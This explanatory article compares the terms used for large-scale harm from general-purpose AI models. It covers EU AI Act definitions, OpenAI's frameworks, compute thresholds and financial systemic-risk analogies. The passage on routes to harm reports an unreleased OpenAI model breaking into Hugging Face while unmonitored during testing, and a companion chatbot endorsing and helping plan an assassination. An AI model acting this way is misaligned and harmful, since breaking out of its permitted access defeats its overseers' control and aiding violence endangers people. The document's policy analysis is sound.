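# Systemic, catastrophic and frontier risk: the terms for large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models

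## What a general-purpose AI model is, and the parts of a risk

A general-purpose AI model is an AI model that can perform many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One such model can serve millions of people and thousands of businesses, so lawmakers, developers and researchers now use several terms for the large-scale harm it might do: systemic risk, catastrophic risk, frontier risk, existential risk and accumulative risk. These terms overlap but are not interchangeable, and the same term can mean different things in different documents.

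OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rates its model Astra as its first at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability (*Path to Astra*, 1 September 2026). Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover flaws that nobody knew about in a wide range of well-defended computer systems and work out how to attack through them, with no human directing it along the way. Three different terms for large-scale harm apply to a model this capable. European law uses "systemic risk", which it ties to the most advanced capabilities and to effects that can spread at scale. Californian law uses "catastrophic risk", which it ties to a casualty or damage figure and a single incident. OpenAI's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars.

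On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the European and Californian rules. It uses "systemic" for both legal categories, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. According to a note in its introduction, the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

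The three terms cover different events. If a pathogen engineered with a model's help killed ten thousand people, all three would apply. If attackers used a model to shut down a port and caused $3 billion of damage, the harm would exceed the billion-dollar threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's. A covert campaign to swing an election may kill nobody and destroy no property, so it can fall below both thresholds, but the European definition of systemic risk also includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in its compliance document, but its 2025 Preparedness Framework has no category for it. OpenAI's threshold may also change, since the company announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting that framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

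### Two names for one kind of model

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. It appears in Article 3 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 3 Definitions*.

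A model is one component of a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a model, at one time GPT-4, with other software such as a content filter, as Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues explain in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024). They also use "general" fairly loosely. They count a biology model as general-purpose if it can both solve chemical synthesis equations and write treatment plans, even though it works only in biology.

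The other common name, "foundation model", came from researchers at Stanford University in August 2021. It describes how developers train one large model on broad data, which they or others then adapt to many tasks. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no provision for such technology. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the council of member-state governments, circulated a compromise text that added one, using the term "general purpose". The governments kept "general purpose AI system" in their position of December 2022. The European Parliament preferred "foundation model" in June 2023, and the final Act uses "general-purpose AI model". American statutes use "foundation model". Policy discussion in Britain and the United States often uses "frontier model" as well, which strictly means a model at or near the most capable level of its time.

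Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, objects that "general-purpose AI" is a legal construct with little or no history in research, and that it makes a changing field look more stable than it is. However, Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, note that computer scientists such as Stuart Russell had already used the phrase for artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability at most tasks. Khutsishvili heard Russell define it similarly at a recent talk in Cambridge. A lawyer may therefore use the phrase for a product already on sale, while a computer scientist may mean a system that nobody has yet built.

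### Why the missing purpose is a problem for law

European product law sets requirements according to a product's intended use. Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics used to reinforce or drain ground. Manufacturers must meet different technical standards depending on whether they sell the fabric for roads or for dams. Intended use also matters in consumer law. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres too tall for the competitions the buyer wanted it for.

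The Commission wrote the AI Act on this pattern. A system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider has in mind and describes in the instructions and sales material, helped determine whether the system counted as high-risk. It also determined how accurate the system had to be, what data the provider should train it on and how far to test it. This approach works for software that sorts job applications.

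It works badly for a model that can sort job applications, play chess and draft contracts. OpenAI did not set out to train GPT-4 for chess, but the model can play it, though not very well, presumably because its training data included games. Researchers have also used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that American courts consult to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The provider of such a model cannot choose data that represent the affected population, because it does not know which population that will be. Nor can it prepare for every use, as a fabric maker can prepare for its fabric to be used in roads and dams. Passing the duty to the user does not help much, because a school or a local authority would need access to the training data and usually the means to retrain the model. Boine and Rolnick doubt that many have the resources.

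Lawmakers at first proposed that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", in a compromise text of November 2021 excerpted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). Putting such a system on the market would therefore not in itself have triggered any obligations. The final Act does put duties on the provider of the model. Because there is no intended purpose to regulate, the Act looks to the model's capabilities, and the duties are heavier where these match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

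Capability is hard to measure, so regulators also look at training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to belong to the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10²⁵ of these operations (a one followed by 25 zeros).

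### Risk, hazard, harm and capability

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. It does not specify how to combine them, but the usual method is to multiply. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths are then equal risks, each with ten expected deaths. A rule that counts only harms above 500 deaths would include the first and exclude the second. Many of the terms for large-scale AI harm set a minimum severity like this, so they exclude harms below it however probable those harms are.

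In everyday speech, people mix up risk with capability, hazard and harm. A pan of oil on a gas ring shows the difference. The ring's ability to heat the oil until it catches fire is a capability. The pan of hot oil is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. A burnt hand or a burnt house is a harm. The risk is how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. The risk can change even when the ring doesn't, since a lid within reach lowers it and a toddler in the kitchen raises it.

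The same holds for a model that can find flaws in software. Its ability to find them is a capability, the model in reach of a criminal group is a hazard, and a hospital with no working computers is a harm. Standards bodies use different terms. Gipiškis and colleagues say "risk source" for what other international standards call a hazard. They also count negative social developments as harms, alongside negative events, so a harm can include damage that has no identifiable date.

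OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists capabilities and risks in separate columns. In biology and chemistry, one capability threshold is that a model can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. The associated risk is that terrorist attacks of this kind become more likely and more frequent. Astra's "Critical" rating therefore describes its capability. The resulting risk depends on who gets access and whether the safeguards hold.

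Khutsishvili doubts that the Act's definition of risk suits these models. The definition comes from law and insurance, where people can foresee harms and assign probabilities to them. Nobody can do that with confidence for a model whose effects depend on millions of users and their surroundings. Developers' practice partly supports this doubt. OpenAI reports that it estimates both severity and probability for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, but the risk tiers in its governance framework describe model capabilities and give no probabilities. The company calls its method for harmful manipulation exploratory. However, the definition does not require a number, and a rough ranking of likelihoods is also a judgement about probability. In practice, developers may end up assessing capability instead of risk, because they can test a model's capabilities but mostly cannot test its risks.

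### Three routes to harm

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Boine and Rolnick cite researchers who took an open-source drug-discovery model and reversed the setting that steered it away from toxic molecules. The model then suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons. It was a specialised model, but a general-purpose model can be misused in the same way. The data were sound, nothing had broken, and the ability that helped find drugs also helped find weapons. The AI Act uses the word more narrowly, defining "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of a system outside its intended purpose. That definition is hard to apply to a model without an intended purpose.

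In a malfunction, the model does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. For example, lawyers have filed briefs citing court cases that a chatbot had invented. The most extreme malfunction is loss of control, where a system acts outside the control of its developer or user and nobody can readily bring it back. OpenAI's definition includes autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. During testing in 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin reports that no monitoring was running on the model because the company had underestimated it. The model escaped its developer's control, but whether this was loss of control in the full sense depends on how readily OpenAI could stop it. The model also may not have counted as a "general-purpose AI model" under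 the wording of the AI Act, because it had not been released.

Harm can also come from widespread ordinary use, without misuse or malfunction. Boine and Rolnick mention a gradual loss of critical thinking among people who rely on these systems, and a concentration of power in a few companies as one or two models become part of everyone's routines. Each use may be harmless or even helpful, but together they do damage that a test of the model before release would not show.

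Some real cases involve two routes to harm at once, misuse and product failure. For example, a man who tried to assassinate the Queen of England in 2021 had told Replika, a companion chatbot, about his goal, and the chatbot endorsed it and helped him plan.

### Five questions to ask of any risk term

The definitions of large-scale AI harm differ in length and legal style, but most of the disagreements between them are about five questions.

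1. How large must the harm be? Some definitions set a figure in deaths, injuries or money. Others, like the European one, ask for a "significant" impact and leave the size to judgement. Money and lives are not interchangeable here: a definition that counts only deaths and property will miss a stolen election, however grave.

2. What must cause it? A definition may accept any harm that involves a model, or only harm from listed causes such as help with a biological weapon. It may also demand a link to the most advanced capabilities, in which case damage that an older and weaker model could equally have done falls outside. Some definitions admit all three routes to harm and some only misuse and malfunction.

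3. How does it spread? An attack on one power station can be terrible and stay where it is. A flaw in a model that a thousand companies have built into their products turns up in all of them, perhaps on the same day. Certain definitions make this kind of spread a condition, while others look only at the size of the result.

4. Must it be one event, or may it accumulate? A thousand AI-assisted frauds of $1 million each add up to $1 billion, but a rule that requires a single incident would see a thousand small cases, unless someone could show that they belonged together. OpenAI's framework has a related test. To qualify for its closest tracking, a severe harm must be felt at once or be impossible to remedy, which makes it hard for slow damage to qualify while a remedy still exists.

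5. How much must the model have contributed? Attackers managed without AI for a long time. The extra risk that a model adds to what was already possible is its marginal risk: if an attack would succeed two times in a hundred without the model and three times with it, the model accounts for one of the three. Everything then depends on the baseline. OpenAI asks whether the outcome was out of reach with existing tools, and gives those available in 2021 as its example. A developer who compared each new model with last month's rivals could find a small addition every time, while the total risk kept climbing.

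## Systemic risk in finance, and how far it fits AI

"Systemic risk" is a finance term for trouble that begins in one bank or market and ends with businesses elsewhere unable to borrow. Officials used the term before economists had a theory of it. The Atlanta Fed, in *What Is Systemic Risk Anyway* (2009), searched a database of economics papers and found that the term first appeared in a title in 1994, in a review of a book by a World Bank economist.

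Many people who used the term "systemic risk" had no precise definition in mind. The law professor Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, compared three definitions then in use. They differed on the trigger, which could be any event, a modest economic shock or a single trader's default. They also differed on the result, which ranged from volatile prices to a series of losses along a chain of institutions. They shared only the idea that a trigger sets off a chain of bad economic consequences.

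### Three definitions

In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 governments asked for guidelines on which institutions and markets were systemically important. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates financial regulators) responded in October with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). The guidance defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is "caused by an impairment of all or parts of the financial system" and "has the potential to have serious negative consequences for the real economy". The real economy is the part that produces goods and services.

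The definition excludes events that meet only one of its two conditions. A fall in house prices can badly damage the economy by making families spend less, but it is systemic under this definition only if it also interrupts a financial service, for example because banks that lost money on mortgages cut their lending. A breakdown in share trading that has no noticeable effect outside finance is not systemic either. The initial shock can come from anywhere, including outside finance.

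EU law has a similar definition for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which oversees the EU's financial system as a whole. Since a 2019 amendment, Article 2(c) of *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) has defined systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have "serious negative consequences" for the real economy of the EU or of at least one member state, "and for the functioning of the internal market". The lawmakers dropped the words about impairment and added the internal market.

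Schwarcz's own working definition of systemic risk is narrower. An economic shock, such as the failure of a bank or a market, must trigger a chain of failures or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, and this must make capital more expensive or harder to get. Schwarcz distinguishes this from *systematic* risk, the ordinary market downturn that hits nearly every investor and can't be avoided by diversifying. Schwarcz also warns against using "systemic" after the fact as a political label for any large financial failure.

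The word "chain" in Schwarcz's definition matters for AI. If a hundred banks use the same faulty software and all stop working at once, the 2009 definition covers the event, as long as it could seriously harm the economy. Schwarcz's definition fits poorly, because nothing has passed from one bank to the next. *What is systemic risk* describes another definition, based on similar exposures instead of direct causation, in which a severe loss at one firm leads investors to doubt every other firm that the same shock might have hit.

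### How one failure becomes many

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the ESRB's scientific committee, divides the sources of financial systemic risk into five: liquidity mismatch, common exposure, interconnectedness, lack of substitutes, and leverage (the use of borrowed money). An invented example with three banks shows how several of these work. The figures are in millions of euros, and capital is what remains for the owners once the bank has paid its debts.

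| Bank | Loans to businesses | Loan to another bank | Deposits | Debt to another bank | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 70 | 24 (to B) | 6 |
| B | 76 | 24 (to A) | 75 | 20 (to C) | 5 |
| C | 80 | 20 (to B) | 96 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose some of A's borrowers go bankrupt and its business loans lose 18 of their value. A now has assets of 82 and debts of 94, so it fails. Its depositors take their 70 first, which leaves 12 for B, half of what B lent. B's loss of 12 is more than its capital of 5, so B fails too. B has 88 left and pays its depositors 75, leaving 13 for C, which lent it 20. C loses 7 but has capital of only 4, so it is 3 short of what it owes its depositors.

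B and C lost money only on their loans to other banks, which is called contagion through exposures. The original loss of 18 used up the three banks' combined capital of 15, and the remaining 3 fell on C's depositors or their insurer. If B had held 13 of capital instead of 5, with correspondingly fewer deposits, it would have survived A's failure and repaid C in full. Real banking networks are rarely a straight line like this one. Often many small banks have lent to one large bank at the centre, and its failure hits all of them at once.

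Common exposure can make banks fail together even if they have not lent to each other. If a recession takes 7 percent off the value of all business loans, bank A loses 7 against capital of 6, B loses 5.3 against 5, and C loses 5.6 against 4. All three fail, and each would have failed even if the other two had survived. Cecchetti and colleagues compare this to an ecosystem without diversity, which a single change in climate can destroy.

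In a fire sale, the banks' own selling drives prices down. If A needs cash and sells its loans in a hurry, buyers offer less, and the lower price then applies to the similar loans that B and C hold. A 7 percent fall ruins them just as the recession did. American officials feared something like this in 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management neared default after Russia stopped paying its bonds. The fund's trading partners would have rushed to close hundreds of billions of dollars of transactions at once, and prices would have moved sharply against them. The Federal Reserve brokered a settlement of the fund's debts, so nobody knows how bad the sale would have been.

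Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and make loans that borrowers repay over years. They often keep less than 5 percent of deposits in cash, as Schwarcz notes, so even a sound bank can fail in a run, when many customers try to withdraw their money at once. Fear can then spread to customers of other banks, who cannot easily tell which banks are sound. About two thousand American banks a year failed between 1930 and 1933, and historians still disagree about how much of this was contagion. One study that Schwarcz cites attributes between a third and a half of the failures to contagion and chains of illiquidity, while another finds that most banks failed because of their own weaknesses.

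### How regulators score a bank

Regulators give the largest banks a score for systemic importance, and banks with high scores must hold extra capital. The method appears in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks*, part of the international rules for banks. The score is based on 13 indicators in five categories, with each category worth 20 percent. A supervisor who wanted to score AI models the same way could look for rough counterparts, such as those in the last column.

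| Category | What the committee measures | A possible counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Number of users and tasks |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities issued | Products and other models built on it |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting and trading volume | Time and cost of switching to another model |
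| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale | Difficulty of finding and repairing a fault |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | Number of countries that depend on it |

For each indicator, the committee divides a bank's amount by the total for all the banks in its sample and multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures therefore scores 300 for size. If it scored 200, 250, 150 and 350 in the other categories, its overall score would be the average, 250. The cut-off for the list is 130, although supervisors can add a bank below it. Under the thresholds BIS publishes, a bank that scores 250 must hold extra capital equal to 1.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The surcharge runs from 1 percent in the lowest band to 3.5 percent in the highest.

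The 2026 list of global systemically important banks has 29 banks, according to the Chinese business news report *2026年全球系统重要性银行名单出炉 我国五大银行分组保持不变* (Yicai, 2026). A bank's position can change from year to year. Walker (2026), in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*, reported that in the latest assessment the capital surcharge for the French bank BNP Paribas rises to 2 percent and the surcharge for Japan's MUFG falls to 1 percent.

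The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. On the same principle, a carefully tested model that runs in ten thousand hospitals would score far higher than a recklessly built one that hardly anybody uses. Training compute, which triggers the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk, is not in the table's last column. Compute gives some indication of what a model can do, but it does not determine how widely the model is used, since even a small model may run in every hospital in a country.

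The 2009 guidance also warns that a sharp line between systemic and other institutions can miss real threats, because importance is a matter of degree and changes with circumstances. In a weak economy, even a minor bank's failure can set off a wider loss of confidence. Very specific criteria also encourage firms to game them. The Basel Committee still chose a numerical cut-off, but combines it with bands, supervisors' judgement and a review every three years.

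### Ten hospitals and one model

The financial idea of systemic risk fits AI best where many institutions depend on one model or provider. Suppose ten hospitals use AI to manage drug orders, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing its system on a given day. The expected number of failures that day is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1, whether the hospitals use different systems with unrelated faults or share one model that works everywhere or fails everywhere. But if they share a model, there is a 1 percent chance that all ten lose their systems on the same day.

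But the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 10⁻² with the shared model and 10⁻²⁰ (0.01 to the tenth power) with truly separate systems. The city would lose every hospital's system about once in a hundred days with the shared model, while the expected time between such losses with separate systems is far longer than the age of the universe. Engineers call the shared model's failure a common-cause failure, in which many units fail at once because they share a component or a flaw.

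The shared model can even look safer, because at least one hospital has a failure on only 1 percent of days, compared with 9.6 percent with separate systems. A manager who cares only about one hospital has no reason to prefer either arrangement. The city has reason to prefer separate systems, because it can send patients from one stricken hospital to the other nine, but not when all ten are down. If each failure did the same damage regardless of how many others happened that day, the two arrangements would have the same expected harm.

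Real hospitals are less independent than the calculation assumes, because they share power lines, suppliers and weather. Even partial sharing matters. If only a tenth of each hospital's 1 percent daily chance of failure came from a shared model and the rest from local faults, all ten would still fail together about once in a thousand days. In practice, the chance that they all fail together is roughly the chance that the shared part fails.

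Cecchetti and colleagues give a real example that did not depend on AI. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers around the world, and staff had to repair each one by hand. The computers failed because they had all received the same update, not because the fault spread from one to another.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmland planted with a single crop, for many organisations making decisions with the same algorithm or closely related ones. It can do harm even when nothing breaks down. Suppose that ten employers use software that wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If their programs make unrelated mistakes, a good applicant who applies to all ten has a one-in-ten-billion chance of being rejected by all of them. If they use the same program and it judges the applicant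 the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, but with a shared program the applicants wrongly rejected by one employer are rejected by the others too.

In finance, the worry is that firms with similar models will buy and sell at the same time. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that this is an old problem. Risk managers already learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and the four largest sellers of risk-management software hold more than half of that market. They think AI may make this herding worse. Others argue that AI could make markets more efficient because it processes information better than people do. Cecchetti and colleagues reply that this holds only in perfect markets, which do not exist.

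Dependence on a shared model can also be hard to see. Two banks may buy software from different companies without knowing that both products use the same underlying model. Supervisors' stress tests of banks use tables of who has lent to whom, which capture this kind of dependence badly. Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires (2024), in *The European Union's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, add that AI providers may depend on a few cloud-computing companies, and that authorities have incomplete data on how far banks rely on either. They compare AI providers to the plumbing of the financial system, which makes the providers potentially systemically important in their own right. But in practice, regulators apply that label almost only to banks, insurers and market infrastructure such as payment systems.

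Cecchetti and colleagues also match eleven existing features of AI against their five sources of systemic risk. The difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five, while concentration among providers and the uniformity of models each contribute to four. Speed also matters, because automated trading leaves less time to stop a fall in prices. These matches are the researchers' judgements and don't show how strongly each feature contributes, so a feature that contributes to two sources could be more dangerous than one that contributes to four.

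They think financial authorities' existing tools are probably sufficient, with adjustments to capital rules, emergency lending and trading halts. They are less confident about concentration, uniform models and cyberattacks, which may need fundamental changes to regulation. This exception is awkward because the comparison between banks and AI works best for concentration and uniformity. The EU's financial-stability authorities also have no power over AI providers, which are not financial institutions and mostly have their headquarters outside the EU.

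Neither research team expects AI law to fill the gap. Keller and colleagues, who followed the AI Act's drafting until February 2023, found that its "high risk" category left out financial systemic risk. Cecchetti and colleagues, writing after the Act had passed, still saw it mainly as protection for individuals. The final Act does have a category called systemic risk, but lawmakers wrote their own definition of it.

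### Where the comparison misleads

Now suppose that one person uses one model to design a pathogen and releases it. The death toll could be far higher than that of any hospital outage. The disease would spread from person to person, as epidemic models describe, but the harm would not depend on a network of banks, hospitals or other AI users to pass it along. Harm that does depend on such a network would shrink if the model had no other users. The outage would then affect only one hospital, while the epidemic would be just as bad.

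In finance, too, a loss can be large without being systemic. The failure of the hedge fund Amaranth posed little systemic risk because its losses fell in a small, isolated market, according to an analysis that Schwarcz cites. Officials worried about Long-Term Capital Management, however, because it had such large positions with so many other institutions.

Calling both kinds of AI harm "systemic" can also lead to the wrong remedy, because more variety among models makes a common-cause failure less likely but successful misuse more likely. Variety protects the hospitals because the ten systems are unlikely to all fail on the same day. An attacker, however, needs only one model with weak safeguards. If ten developers offer equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaving a usable gap in its safeguards, the chance of at least one gap is 9.6 percent, compared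 with 1 percent for a single developer.

Financial tools for managing systemic risk do not transfer easily to AI either. Capital works for banks because their losses are also in money. In the three-bank example, 8 more of capital at B would have saved both B and C. An AI developer can hold money to compensate victims, and Cecchetti and colleagues suggest making providers bear some of the risk, which would at least give them a reason to be careful. But money held in reserve does not reverse a death or restore a hospital's drug orders that night.

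A balance sheet shows what a bank owns and owes in figures that a supervisor can add up. AI has no agreed equivalent, so nobody can say how much of its safety margin a model has used up. A register of which hospitals and banks depend on which models would help with common-cause failures, but it would reveal little about misuse.

A lender of last resort is usually a central bank, which lends to a sound bank that has run out of cash. It can do this within hours because it creates the money. No institution can create a working substitute for a failed AI model in the same way. The nearest equivalents are a second model on standby and staff who still know how to do the job by hand, and hospitals have to arrange both in advance. Trading halts are easier to apply to AI, since a provider can suspend a model that malfunctions. But if ten hospitals depend on that model, suspending it causes the outage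 they fear. Regulators face the same problem with banks that are "too big to fail", which are hard to let close because so many others depend on them.

### Is society the system?

One reply to these objections is that they take "system" too narrowly. The dictionary meaning of "systemic" is "of or pertaining to a system", which is not limited to banks. Financial regulators care about banks largely because of what their failure does to everybody else, and the 2009 definition requires damage to the real economy. On this view, society is the system at risk, and an epidemic or a stolen election can disrupt it as badly as a banking crisis.

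Sectors depend on one another, so a regulator who looks at one at a time will miss some of the danger. Cecchetti and colleagues describe how the failure of an AI system that runs a power grid could halt digital payments and quickly become a financial crisis. A regulator using a definition of systemic risk limited to finance would recognize that event late, and one using a definition limited to energy might miss the effect on payments altogether.

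The financial definitions distinguish the system that fails from the wider economy that is harmed. If society is treated as both, any sufficiently large harm counts as systemic, and the word means little more than "very bad". That is close to the political label that Schwarcz warned against. It also gives regulators no guidance, because preventing a common-cause failure and stopping a lone attacker require different and sometimes opposite measures.

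The reply works better when its defenders can name the parts of the system and explain how failure reaches many of them. They can do this for the power grid, where electricity connects power stations, payment networks and banks. They can also do it for ten hospitals that use the same model, where failure comes from a shared flaw rather than spreading from one hospital to the next. A false story that a chatbot gives to millions of voters might also count as systemic, since the voters all rely on one source. A bomb that one person builds with a model's help would not, however many people it killed, unless it hit something many others depend on.

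## Systemic risk in European law and in the international safety report

The European legal definition of systemic risk covers some harms that the financial definitions leave out, including a biological attack by one person with a model's help. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models that has a "significant impact on the Union market". That impact must come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

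The European Commission has a much shorter version, "risks from the most advanced models", which keeps only the first of these conditions.

### The definition, clause by clause

The capability clause has no counterpart in finance. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever a better model appears. A model that could guide a novice through a dangerous experiment as well as any rival in 2025 had a high-impact capability then, but it may fall below the threshold by 2027, even though the experiment is just as dangerous. A court could avoid this by comparing every model with the best ones of 2024, when the Act became law, but then nearly every new model would eventually qualify. The text does not make clear which comparison is correct.

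On a strict reading, "specific to" also excludes any harm that a weaker model could equally have caused. The ten hospitals that share one model would face the same danger if the model were old and simple, so their case may fail the first test of the European definition even though it best fits the financial idea of systemic risk.

The market clause is closer to the EU's definition of financial systemic risk, which also mentions the internal market. Neither definition gives a figure for the damage. There is a legal reason for the AI Act to mention the market, since the EU's power to pass the Act rests mainly on its power to regulate that market. Read literally, though, the clause fits some harms poorly. An epidemic would easily satisfy it by closing businesses in many countries, but a covert campaign that swung one country's election might not disturb trade at all, even though the Act lists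 harm to society as a whole.

Reach, meaning how many people and businesses use a model, is similar to size in the Basel Committee's score for banks. Under the Act, a risk can be systemic because of the model's reach or because of the harms the Act lists. The Act also defines every risk in terms of harm, so the reach criterion presumably covers harms that are not listed, such as small losses at a very large number of firms.

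The last clause, on propagation, is the closest to the language of finance. A value chain runs from a model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to their customers. A flaw in the model can travel down that chain into every product. A pathogen fits less well because it spreads from person to person, but the ability to help design one does travel down the chain, since each product built on the model might offer the same help to another attacker. The clause requires only that the impact *can* spread in this way.

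Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act widens the term "systemic risk". In finance, the term refers to risks that arise inside a system. The Act adds risks that arise from the interaction between models and society, such as weaker democratic processes or deeper inequality. This usage is closer to that of a 2003 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, than to that of banking law. Carey cites the report's definition, under which a risk is systemic if it affects systems that a society depends on, such as health, transport, the environment and telecommunications.

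The AI Act's recitals explain its purpose but impose no duties of their own. The examples in *Recital 110* include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital also mentions weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and bias that harms individuals or communities. Its last example is a chain reaction, set off by one event, that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". A model failure that stopped a city's electricity and then its payments and trains would follow a pattern familiar to bank regulators. Because a city is much smaller than the EU, and a community can be smaller still, the example suggests that the harm can fall far short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

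### Which models are covered

The Act first classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and the model's provider then has to work out which systemic risks it poses. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if suitable technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

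Under the first route, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. Engineers usually estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, operations, just under the threshold.

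That estimate covers only the main training run. The AI Act's *Recital 111* also counts other work meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. If fine-tuning added 0.8 × 10²⁴ operations and generating synthetic data added 0.5 × 10²⁴, the total would be 1.03 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply.

The same recital calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. Carey points out that a model below the threshold could be dangerous if a company built it into critical infrastructure, and that one above it might pose no systemic risk. Developers can also make a model more capable without bringing it closer to the threshold by using more compute when it answers questions and less when they train it.

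Designation by the Commission addresses the first error. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmarks, autonomy, scalability, the tools the model can use, and its reach. Ten thousand registered business users in the EU is one sign of wide reach. But as Carey notes, the Annex gives no weights, so it does not show how to rank a less capable model with many users against a highly capable one with few.

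Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission without delay. The provider may argue that the model's "specific characteristics" mean it poses no systemic risk, but the burden of proof is on the provider. Providers can also ask the Commission to reassess a model it has already designated.

Carey estimated in 2025 that about 25 models exceeded the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the Act already gives it. In October 2025 its research arm published six studies on the classification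 of models, one of which considered reach as a criterion, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the wider criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still had not committed to a new figure, although tens of models were about to pass the old one.

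Whether the compute threshold should be raised or lowered depends on which models the class is supposed to contain. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper hardware lets more developers cross it with models that are no longer near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. The case for raising it is stronger if the class is supposed to contain the most advanced models, and the case for lowering it is stronger if the class is supposed to contain the dangerous ones.

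The EU amended the Act through a regulation of 8 July 2026, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares with the original text. The regulation's best-known change postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. It also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains. One example is a chatbot from a company that trains its own model.

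### What the Code of Practice adds

The definition does not specify what engineers should test. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, is meant to do so. Companies can choose to sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Code does not give companies a legal presumption of compliance, as a harmonised technical standard would, although the Commission presents the two as comparable. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

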